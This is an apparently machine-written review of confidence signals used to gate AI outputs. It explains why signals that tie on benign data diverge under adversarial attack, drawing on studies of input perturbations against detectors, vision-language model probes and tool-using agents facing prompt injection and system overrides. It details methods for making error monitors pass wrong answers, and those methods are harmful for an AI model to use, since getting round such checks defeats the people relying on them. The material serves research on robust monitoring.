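# Confidence signals that perform alike on ordinary data but differ under optimization

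## What are confidence signals, and when do two of them count as equally good?

A confidence signal is a number that a person or program uses to decide whether to trust an AI system's output. Many systems answer only when this number passes a threshold, and otherwise abstain, hand the case to a person or raise an alarm. The rule that applies the threshold is called a gate, and the overall practice is called selective prediction. Engineers usually choose between signals by their scores on benign data, which is test data that nobody has chosen or altered to move the signal. Two signals can score equally well on benign data but perform differently once an attacker, a selection procedure or a training process optimizes against them.

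*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women who attended breast screening at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Software called Vara MG scored every examination but labelled only the cases at the two ends of its scale. It tagged 56.7% as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, leaving roughly 42% unlabelled. Radiologists still read every scan. Doctors later confirmed 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal. If the screening sites had relied on the tag alone, those cancers would have been silent failures, the usual name for errors that pass a check unnoticed.

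A language model can also decide for itself which questions to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When GPT-4o had to choose an option, it got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option, to decline, and a prompt that urged caution and warned (falsely) that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%. This looks like a poor trade-off, because GPT-4o gave less than half as many right answers as before and its accuracy rose by only about five percentage points.

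### Measuring a gate

Coverage is the share of cases that a gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases. In that experiment, GPT-4o's coverage was 43.4% and its selective risk was 30.9%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines both in symbols. A classifier m has a scoring function g and a threshold τ. The system outputs m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and rejects x otherwise. Coverage is then P(g(x) ≥ τ), and selective risk is P(m(x) is wrong | g(x) ≥ τ). Lowering τ raises coverage and, if the signal is at all informative, also raises risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible τ.

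In an example small enough to work out by hand, two invented signals, A and B, each score the same ten answers, six of them right and four wrong.

| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | yes | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 4 | yes | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5 | yes | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 6 | yes | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 7 | yes | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 8 | no | 0.55 | 0.74 |
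| 9 | no | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 10 | no | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Suppose the gate accepts any score of 0.80 or more. It then accepts answers 1 to 5 with signal A and answers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 with signal B. Each accepted set contains one error, so both signals have 50% coverage and 20% selective risk.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. It is the probability that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and here the positives are the right answers. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 is a reversed ranking. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Signal A places answer 1, which is wrong, above all six right answers and so loses six pairs; it wins the other 18. Signal B has four right answers above answer 9, four above answer 8, five above answer 10 and five above answer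 1, which also makes 18. Both signals therefore have an AUROC of 18/24, or 0.75. (A pair with equal scores would count as half a win.)

But the risk–coverage curves differ. At 40% coverage, signal A's confident error gives it a risk of 25%, while signal B makes no errors. At 70% coverage, A does better, with one error in seven cases to B's two. A clinic that could send most cases to a doctor would therefore want B, while one that had to automate most of them would want A.

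A common way to reduce the curve to one number is to take the error rate among the r highest-scoring cases and average it over every r, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does for an X-ray classifier. Lower is better, and the result is 0.36 for signal A and 0.20 for signal B. Traub and colleagues object to this average because a few confident errors dominate it. Their alternative averages the probability that a case is both wrong and accepted, and it depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

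(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This measure is 0.14 for both A and B. It is probably the fairer summary for comparing methods in general. For a safety monitor, though, a single error at the very top of the ranking may matter most, so the older average has some merit there.

Calibration is a different property from ranking. A signal is calibrated if answers that score 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and so on for every other score. Signal A averages 0.725 over ten answers, of which six are right, so its scores are too high on average. Shrinking every score by the same factor would correct the average without changing the order, and hence without changing the AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue more generally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a recalibration that preserves the order of the cases also preserves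 which cases a gate accepts at each level of coverage. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It can reorder a few cases, but in their image-classification experiments it improved calibration and left selective performance largely unchanged.

So recalibration can fix a signal that ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated, but it can't fix one that doesn't rank them at all. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, for all 19 raw confidence methods and all 20 recalibrated variants on 306 examples from three adversarial safety datasets, even though the model's majority-vote answer was right 76.8% of the time.

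Each AUROC also measures a signal's performance on only one question. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes two AUROCs for each signal. The first measures how well the signal separates records that contain an error from clean records. Among the records with an error, the second measures how well the signal separates those where the model goes on to a wrong answer from those where it recovers. A signal can be perfect at detecting errors and useless for predicting whether the model will recover from them, so two signals with the same AUROC on one question may have very different AUROCs on the other.

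### The families of signal

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence and sorts them by whether they use token probabilities, consistency between samples, or self-report. There are about eight families in all, including signals that need a model's internals or a second model.

The simplest confidence signal is output probability. An image classifier assigns a probability to each label, and the largest one serves as the signal. For a language model, the signal is the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) it generated. Entropy is another signal, calculated from the whole distribution. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely.

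Stated confidence is what a model reports when asked how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten confidence classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Agreement between samples needs no self-report, because the system answers the same question several times and the signal is the share of answers that match the chosen one. Semantic versions first group answers that mean the same thing.

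Probes are small classifiers or regressions that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using the activations just before it answered. The probes accounted for 58% of the variance in the model's probability-based confidence and 39% in its stated confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Another signal is a new input's distance from the training data, usually measured in the model's own internal representation. This distance measures novelty more than error, and the model can still get a familiar-looking input wrong.

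Ensembles measure confidence from the average or the disagreement of several models. Averaging five separately trained networks improved selective performance more than any other method Rabanser and Papernot compared. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built their ensemble from different vendors' language models because a single model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. Even in the 5% of cases where a model agreed with itself most, wrong answers diverged more from the other models' answers than right answers did.

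A verifier is a separate model that judges whether an answer is correct or acceptable. Reward models are similar: developers train them on human preferences to score responses, then use the scores to train or steer other models. They matter for gates because doubt about the facts is only one reason to withhold an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, adds two more: the question has no answer, or answering it would conflict with human values. Token probabilities are a weak guide to whether either of these reasons applies.

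### A near-tie

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether repeated sampling adds much to the information already present at the start of a single answer. They located the first token with real content, kept the 100 most probable candidates for that position and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. First-token confidence is then

φ = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −Σ p log p

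H is the entropy. The signal equals 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. Three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 short factual questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, which gives six combinations of model and dataset.

Averaged over the six combinations, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement across ten samples, 0.791 for agreement between the literal strings, and 0.700 for stated confidence. Gabriel and Wang tested whether the lead could be due to chance by comparing the signals on 1,000 resamples of the questions. First-token confidence's lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in three of the six combinations, and they describe the two signals as matching. Semantic agreement takes eleven generations per question plus a separate model to group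 the answers, while first-token confidence takes one generation. An engineer with only these figures would choose first-token confidence, and for short factual questions on benign data that seems the right choice.

The ordering is less stable than it appears from the averages. Stated confidence was clearly the weakest signal overall, but for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA it scored highest, at 0.774, just above first-token confidence at 0.772. Gabriel and Wang also warn that their signal does not reliably catch falsehoods to which the model gives high probability.

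Other tasks produce similar ties. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about tables. Three signals had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.75: agreement between samples, the entropy of the sampled meanings, and agreement between answers when the same table was presented in four formats. Two forms of self-evaluation scored 0.52 and 0.57.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

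In the ten-answer example, signals A and B each let one error through at the 0.80 threshold, but the error was answer 1 for A and answer 9 for B. Real signals can also perform alike overall but make different errors. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with sample agreement in three open reasoning models. With eight samples per question, the two had similar mean AUROCs on mathematics, 0.814 for stated confidence and 0.794 for agreement, partly because each led on different datasets. Stated confidence led by 0.775 to 0.707 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while agreement led by 0.900 to 0.817 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME figures are noisy because there were only 60 problems.

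Del and colleagues then took the unweighted average of the two signals, and the mean AUROC rose to 0.884. Averaging two signals that rank the answers identically leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gain means that stated confidence and agreement misranked different answers, and that averaging corrected some of each signal's errors.

Some signals that perform equally well are much closer to being duplicates. First-token confidence and semantic agreement had a mean correlation of 0.67 in Gabriel and Wang's data, and combining them added only 0.021 to the AUROC. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) introduces a family of signals based on the geometry of a model's written reasoning. The average rank correlations between these signals were 0.91 to 0.94, and combining them did no better than picking one. By contrast,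 Kumaran and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between probability-based and stated confidence.

Two similar AUROCs are therefore not enough to show that two signals are equally good. At a minimum, the comparison should use the same items and estimate sampling error. The risk–coverage curves should also agree near the coverage at which the gate will run. The correlation between the signals, or the gain from combining them, shows whether they fail on the same cases. Even signals that nearly match on all these measures may not hold up equally well under optimization, because the measures describe how each signal ordered a fixed set of cases, not how easily someone could change that order.

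### Three ways to push on a signal

Optimization pressure is any process that searches for inputs, outputs or model weights that move a signal in a desired direction. The budget is the amount of searching allowed. Ordinary drift is a change in the data that happens without anyone searching for cases that would mislead the system. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system went from archived scans to a trial deployment at 12 sites, the distribution of cases shifted and the threshold needed recalibration.

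The most familiar kind of pressure is a change to the input. Someone edits an image or rewrites a prompt, without changing the model, until the signal crosses the threshold. The budget may limit the size of the edit or the number of attempts. An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights and gradients, can calculate which edits will work best, while others can only query the system and observe the result. Most people who do this want to get past the gate, and some want to use what it protects to do harm. Safety testers run the same searches to find weaknesses, and a user who keeps rewording an innocent question until the assistant stops declining it is doing a small version of the same thing. Wen and colleagues describe filters that look for abnormally improbable tokens, which some automated searches leave in a prompt.

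Operators select among outputs inside their own systems, usually to get better answers. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so N is the budget. A system can go from measuring confidence to selecting answers with only a small change. For example, the method of Ghinassi and colleagues samples six answers per question and weights each answer's vote by the geometry of its reasoning. In the main set-up, the system keeps the majority answer regardless of the weights and uses the weighted vote only to measure confidence in it. In a second mode, the weighted vote picks the answer. A wrong answer can then win because its reasoning scores well on geometry, even if no one has altered an input or wanted a bad result.

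Developers apply the remaining kind of pressure when they train the model, with training steps as the budget. Sometimes the signal is part of the objective. Wen and colleagues' survey describes one method that has a model question itself about its answers and uses the resulting confidence scores as training data, and another that trains a reward model on factual preferences and then optimizes a language model's abstentions against it. Both methods aim to make the model more reliable, but training favours anything that raises the score, and better answers are only one way to raise it. A signal can also come under this pressure without appearing in the objective. If a developer retrains every version of a model that sets off a detector and ships the first version that does not, the developer has used the detector to select the model it is meant to monitor.

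## How much do tied signals differ when an attacker alters the input?

Much of the evidence on altered inputs comes from images, because researchers can measure small changes to an image exactly. Each pixel in an ordinary image has three colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by 1, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the signal's gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the signal. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to change all the values in one small step that pushes the signal in the direction the attacker wants. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

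### Two distances on one network

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, compared signals for spotting images of a kind that a network did not see in training. The network was a Vision Transformer, a large image classifier, trained to sort small photographs into the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset. The signals had to separate photographs of those categories from CIFAR-10 photographs, which look similar but show ten other kinds of object. People reach an AUROC of about 0.96 on this task.

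Two of the signals are distances. Both start from z, the list of numbers with which the network represents an image just before it chooses a category. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the centre of a category, and it counts a gap as larger in directions where the training images vary little:

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the centre of category k, and Σ describes how images vary around their category's centre. The signal is the distance to the nearest category. The relative Mahalanobis distance first subtracts MD_0(z), the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images. This removes the part of the distance that isn't specific to any category.

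On unaltered images, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.980 and the relative distance 0.971. Fort then altered 128 of the CIFAR-10 images to make them look familiar to the detector. At a budget of 1/255, the plain distance fell to 0.413, which is worse than chance, and the relative distance fell to 0.718. Choosing the plain distance for its higher score on unaltered images would therefore have gained 0.009 on those images and lost 0.305 under attack. The network's largest output probability, a simpler signal, fell from 0.943 to 0.275. A detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fell from 0.947 to below 0.10.

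The experiment was limited by its small number of images and its simple attack, which took 30 fast-gradient-sign steps of an arbitrary size. Fort estimated each image's score at a budget of 1/255 by interpolating between steps, so a search designed for that budget might have found more damaging images. Fort also altered only the unfamiliar images.

The relative distance's advantage also varied with the set-up. In a version of the network that takes smaller images, the AUROCs after the attack were 0.561 for the plain distance and 0.698 for the relative one. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the figures were 0.345 and 0.432. The advantage disappeared when the attacker could alter fewer pixels. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the network enlarges them to 384 by 384. In the main experiment the attacker altered the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many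 pixels. When Fort restricted the attack to the original pixels, the plain distance kept an AUROC of 0.931 and the relative distance 0.901. So the same budget of 1/255 can be severe or mild, depending on how many values the attacker controls.

### Stronger attacks on more detectors

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested 26 existing combinations of network and signal against PGD attacks at 4/255 and 8/255. Several of the networks were trained to resist attacks. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the results are averages over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

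When both familiar and unfamiliar images were altered at 8/255, all 26 combinations fell below chance, with a best AUROC of 0.415 on CIFAR-10. Only Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, which they trained on altered images, stayed above chance, at 0.693. They point out that altering both kinds of image effectively doubles the attack budget, and they consider it more realistic to alter only one kind. Under that milder attack, some of the older detectors remained slightly useful, with AUROCs of up to 0.664 on CIFAR-10.

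Some of these detectors had earlier looked robust because their developers had attacked the wrong part of the system. OSAD's developers, for example, had tried to change the category that the network chose. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack, OSAD's detection AUROC was 0.813, almost the same as the 0.827 on unaltered images. It fell to 0.544 when they attacked the detection signal itself. A test of a confidence signal therefore has to attack that signal, or something closely tied to it.

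In the same results, the largest output probability and the relative Mahalanobis distance tied exactly on one network, each with a benign AUROC of 0.780. That network was trained on altered familiar images and unaltered unfamiliar ones, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

| Budget | Images altered | Largest probability | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 4/255 | unfamiliar only | 0.654 | 0.595 |
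| 4/255 | familiar only | 0.658 | 0.562 |
| 4/255 | both | 0.514 | 0.337 |
| 8/255 | unfamiliar only | 0.527 | 0.421 |
| 8/255 | familiar only | 0.544 | 0.382 |
| 8/255 | both | 0.285 | 0.075 |

The largest probability did better under all six attacks, although it did much worse than the relative distance in Fort's experiment. Which of two signals does better under attack apparently depends at least on the network that produces them and on how its developers trained it.

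The difference can also depend on which images the attacker can change. On a Vision Transformer not trained to resist attacks, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and a budget of 8/255, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one (0.495 to 0.446) when only the unfamiliar images changed, as they would if someone were trying to get a strange input past a monitor. It did far worse (0.136 to 0.427) when only the familiar images changed, as they would if someone were trying to set off false alarms. A developer who worries about only one of these attacks might reasonably choose a signal that would be a poor choice against the other.

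### Attacks that leave the prediction unchanged

An attacker can also damage a confidence signal without changing any predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a company that lends only to applicants whom its model rates, with high confidence, as likely to repay. If the company monitors the model's accuracy, it will notice an attack that causes new errors, but not one that leads to bad loans by making the model more confident in its existing errors.

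The attack takes one fast-gradient-sign step per image, which lowers the network's confidence if its prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If this changes the prediction, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every try changes the prediction, the attacker leaves the image unaltered. Because the attack only has to reorder images by confidence, it needs smaller alterations than an attack that has to change the predicted category. The attacker must know the right answers or have another model that supplies good guesses.

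Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The signal is the largest output probability, from one network (a ResNet50) or averaged over an ensemble of such networks. The attacker has white-box access, and budgets are given as fractions of the full brightness range.

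| Budget | One network | Ensemble of 3 | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 0.00005 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| 0.0005 | 0.269 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.134 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.511 |

Before the attack, the risks of the single network and the ensemble of ten differed by at most 0.007. At an attack budget of 0.0005, the single network had twice the ensemble's risk. At 0.005, both were close to the worst possible result. A network with error rate e has the highest average risk, about e(1 + ln(1/e)), when it is more confident in every error than in any correct prediction. For a ResNet50 with 24% errors, that maximum is 0.58. The attack raised its risk to 0.555 and left its accuracy at 76.01%.

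The ensembles did best at a budget of about an eighth of one brightness step, which is so small that the alteration would disappear if the attacker had to save the image as an ordinary file. An attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network doesn't have this problem. For other attackers, the relevant row is probably the last one, where the budget is 0.005 (about 1.3 brightness steps) and the ensembles have lost nearly all of their advantage.

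The attacker's access to the network can separate two signals as much as the attack budget does. Galil and El-Yaniv also ran a black-box attack, in which the attacker computes gradients on substitute networks and queries the real one only for its predictions. Before the attack, a ResNet50 and an EfficientNet, a network with a different design, had almost equal risks of 0.070 and 0.069. At a budget of 0.005, the black-box attack raised these to 0.437 and 0.185. All ten substitutes were ResNet50s, so they resembled the ResNet50 target much more than the EfficientNet. With white-box access at the same budget, the risks were 0.555 and 0.553. The EfficientNet therefore looked stronger mostly because the attacker chose poor substitutes for it.

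Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked two more elaborate signals. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged predictions. SelectiveNet is a network with an additional output, the selector, that learns during training which cases to accept. The obvious attack targets the signal itself, through the entropy or the selector, but an attacker can instead target the network's ordinary output probability.

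At the largest white-box budget, the indirect attack did more damage. One SelectiveNet accepted 77.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images with an error rate of 0.67%. At the same coverage, attacking the selector directly raised the error rate to 7.72%, while attacking it indirectly, through the output probability, raised it to 8.29%. For a second SelectiveNet, the rates were 7.47% and 7.96%. At a tenth of the largest budget, the two attacks did equal harm to the first network, and the direct one did slightly more harm to the second. For Monte Carlo dropout on the MobileNetV2 network, the direct attack raised the average risk from about 0.09 to 0.588, and the indirect one raised it to 0.623.

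Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the output probability gives an attacker more direct control over the distance to the boundary between categories. The differences for SelectiveNet are small and come from only two networks, so they are weak evidence about which attack is stronger. More importantly, an attacker who did not target the selector did about as much harm as one who did. Keeping a selector's design secret would therefore probably give little protection against someone who has the rest of the network.

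### Keeping a whole answer fixed

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, applied the same idea to models that answer questions about images. They attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3) on questions from three benchmarks (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE). For each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they used 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

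The test covered seven signals. The first was the probability of the answer's tokens. Two were probes that read the model's internal state, one just before the model answers and the other at the end of the answer. Two more measured how stable the answer is when the internal state is disturbed. The sixth combined the individual signals. The seventh was an "answer-coupled" probe, which reads only the directions in the internal state that decide between each chosen token and its closest alternatives.

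The attacker could change only the image, by up to 8/255, and the model's answer had to stay byte-for-byte identical. The researchers checked this by having the model answer each altered image from scratch, and they excluded the 41 of 12,000 items whose answers changed. For some items, the search found no harmful alteration that preserved the answer. These items kept their original scores, so the attack looks slightly weaker than it would on the remaining items alone.

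In the main test, the attacker knew which answers were right and altered the input to lower confidence in those and raise it in the wrong ones. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven signals was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards it was at most 0.09 in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Across these combinations, 83 of the 84 signal results fell below chance. The exception was the answer-coupled probe for Molmo2 on POPE, which fell from 0.671 to 0.520. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say it stayed above 0.5 partly because many right and wrong answers on POPE consist of the same word, but 0.520 is too close to 0.5 to rule out chance.

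Signals that were nearly tied on benign inputs could also differ under this attack, but even the better one was too weak for a gate to use. For Gemma 3 on VQAv2, the answer-coupled probe had a benign AUROC of 0.715, and the probe that reads the state before the answer had 0.705. Under attack, they fell to 0.336 and 0.086, respectively. For InternVL3.5 on GQA, the answer-coupled probe and token probability had benign AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.745, and both fell to 0.016. Testing the answer-coupled probe only on Gemma 3 might therefore have suggested that it resists this kind of attack better than other signals, which was not true for InternVL3.5.

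An attacker will often not know which answers are right, so one version of the attack uses the model's own confidence as a guide. It lowers the signal where the signal is high and raises it where the signal is low. The researchers ran this version only on the two ordinary probes, because these were the only signals for which they had separate data to decide what counts as high. All 24 AUROCs fell below chance, to between 0.262 and 0.461. The damage is smaller than when the attacker knows which answers are right, because the guide is imperfect. If a signal has an AUROC of 0.80, exactly reversing its ranking gives 0.20, not zero. The better a signal ranks benign answers, therefore, the better it guides an attacker who has no other information about which answers are right.

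Even when the words are fixed, the attacker can still alter the probabilities of all the tokens the model did not choose, and the confidence signals may be correctly reflecting that change. To test this, the researchers capped how far the whole probability distribution could move at each position in the answer, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With a cap of 0.2, the probe at the end of the answer still fell below chance in all 12 combinations and kept 62% of its original drop on average. With a cap of 0.05, it kept 36%, and only four combinations stayed below chance.

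The objection is therefore partly right. Some of the collapse depends on changes elsewhere in the distribution, but much of it remains when those changes are small. Gemma 3 is the clearest case. Even a harmless one-step change to the input pixels moves its probabilities by about 0.11 on this measure, so a cap of 0.2 lets the attacker move them only a little further. Between 83% and 93% of the drop still remained under that cap.

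### Long answers

Most answers in the main test were short, often a single word. In a further test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues prompted three of the models to reason in writing, which gave median answer lengths of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo2 already wrote longer answers without that prompt, with a median of about 25 tokens. Long answers are much harder to keep identical, and only about 3% of the attack's steps left them unchanged. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack, again at 8/255 and with the right answers known.

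| Model | Probe before the answer | Probe at the end of the answer | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 | 0.515 → 0.082 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 | 0.552 → 0.351 |
| Molmo2 | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 | 0.540 → 0.184 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 | 0.627 → 0.331 |

The first column has one of the closest matches in this literature, with the same kind of probe reaching a benign AUROC of 0.672 on InternVL3.5, 0.676 on Molmo2 and 0.667 on Gemma 3. Under attack, the probe kept most of its value on InternVL3.5 but fell below chance on Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the benign scores.

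The researchers looked for but found nothing else that would have predicted the result. Model size, network design, training for reasoning, usual answer length and the sensitivity of the model's probabilities to small changes in the image did not separate the two groups. The groups differed in how far the attack could move the probe's score on each item, but measuring that requires running the attack.

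These results are the best evidence in the study that a signal inside a model can remain useful at 8/255, but they are modest. An AUROC of 0.62 is a weak basis for a gate, and the probes started below 0.71. Token probability was hardly informative on three of the four models even before the attack, so its collapse there removed little useful information.

### A gate that does more harm than no gate

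A lower AUROC harms a user only through decisions based on the signal, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues also simulated a gate that used the combined signal to decide which answers to let through. They set the threshold to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images and kept it fixed during the attack. They first reused the images they had optimized against token probability rather than the combined signal.

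The worst result was for InternVL3.5 on POPE, where 84.8% of the wrong answers went from rejected to accepted and accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so neither figure describes ordinary use. On POPE as a whole, InternVL3.5 answers 89.5% of questions correctly. When the researchers reweighted the results to that rate, the gate raised accuracy among accepted answers to 96.1% on unaltered images, but the attack cut it to 65.4%, which is worse than if a user had accepted every answer.

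The same was true in eight of the 12 combinations. The gate still helped in the other four, which were all three Gemma 3 combinations and Molmo2 on POPE. On GQA, for example, Gemma 3 was right 75.2% of the time without a gate and 90.1% of the time on the answers the attacked gate accepted. But when the researchers aimed the attack at the gate's own signal, all 12 gates did worse than no gate, and Gemma 3's accuracy on accepted GQA answers fell to 56.5%.

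A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers tried two looser ones, which accepted about 25% and 53% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, more than half of the accepted answers were still wrong in seven or eight of the 12 combinations, depending on the threshold. These simulations assume that the attacker knows which answers are right, so they show what damage is possible rather than what to expect from an ordinary attacker.

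Several other conditions limit the threat. The attacker needs the answering model's gradients and must compute a new alteration for every image. An image built to fool one model reduced the AUROC of token probability on another by at most 0.05, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 on the original target. A single alteration applied to every image did barely better than random noise. Saving the image as a heavily compressed JPEG removed between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move a probe's output. However, compression also changed between 3% and 36% of the models' answers, and the attacker in that test had not planned for it.

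The attack is therefore most realistic against open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private and processes images on its own servers is less exposed to it. Agreement between repeated samples, one of the most common signals for language models, was not among the seven.

### Stated confidence and tool calls

When an attacker alters text, the budget usually limits how many words can change or how far the meaning can drift, because the attacker can't change every input value by a tiny amount. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked the stated confidence of language models. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now several generations old, on questions about medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning.

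Some of their attacks find the words in a question that most affect the stated confidence and replace them with synonyms or introduce typing errors. Another builds a string of trigger words to add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It starts with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, keeps those that lower the model's confidence most, and recombines and mutates them over several generations. These attacks don't require access to the model's internals, because the number that the attacker wants to reduce is in the model's output. A good trigger also works on many questions, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues had to compute their image alterations one at a time.

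The attacks reduced average stated confidence by up to 30%. Answers often changed too, in the worst case for every question the model had originally answered correctly. Both results are less direct evidence about gates than the image experiments. If an attack lowered every stated confidence by the same amount, the ranking of answers would stay the same, and the operator could restore the gate by lowering its threshold. And when the answer changes along with the confidence, lower confidence may be appropriate. The experiments do establish that someone with only ordinary access to a chatbot can lower its stated confidence. A gate that sends uncertain cases to a person would then create more work for that person, which may be the attacker's only goal.

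*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared four signals on AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. The signals were a probe trained only on ordinary tasks, the entropy of the tokens in the tool call, the average log-probability of those tokens, and disagreement between four sampled actions. Wrong actions count as positives, so a good signal scores them higher than right ones. The agents faced ordinary tasks as well as prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in data the agent reads), poisoned tools and an attempt to override the system's instructions.

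These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the three models. Log-probability, which the table leaves out, closely followed entropy.

| Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Disagreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Poisoned tools | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |

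On ordinary tasks, the larger Qwen model's probe and sample disagreement were nearly tied, and entropy's small lead over the probe was not statistically significant. Under system override, the probe fell below chance while the other signals held steady or improved. Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons between the probe and the other signals, across two measures of performance. Only six differences were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all six came from this model under system override. The probe fell only from 0.621 to 0.575 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.699 to 0.621 for the third model, GLM-4.6V-Flash. It is unknown why the larger Qwen model's probe fell below chance.

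This experiment can't show that token entropy is the more robust signal, because the adversarial conditions were fixed in advance and targeted the agent's behaviour. Nobody searched for inputs that would move the probe or the entropy. The result shows that a probe can break when conditions differ from those in its training data, even if the attacker doesn't know about the probe. Entropy's steadiness here is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who optimizes against it. In the experiments of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, token probability, a closely related signal, collapsed under direct attack on every model.

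### Moderate and large budgets

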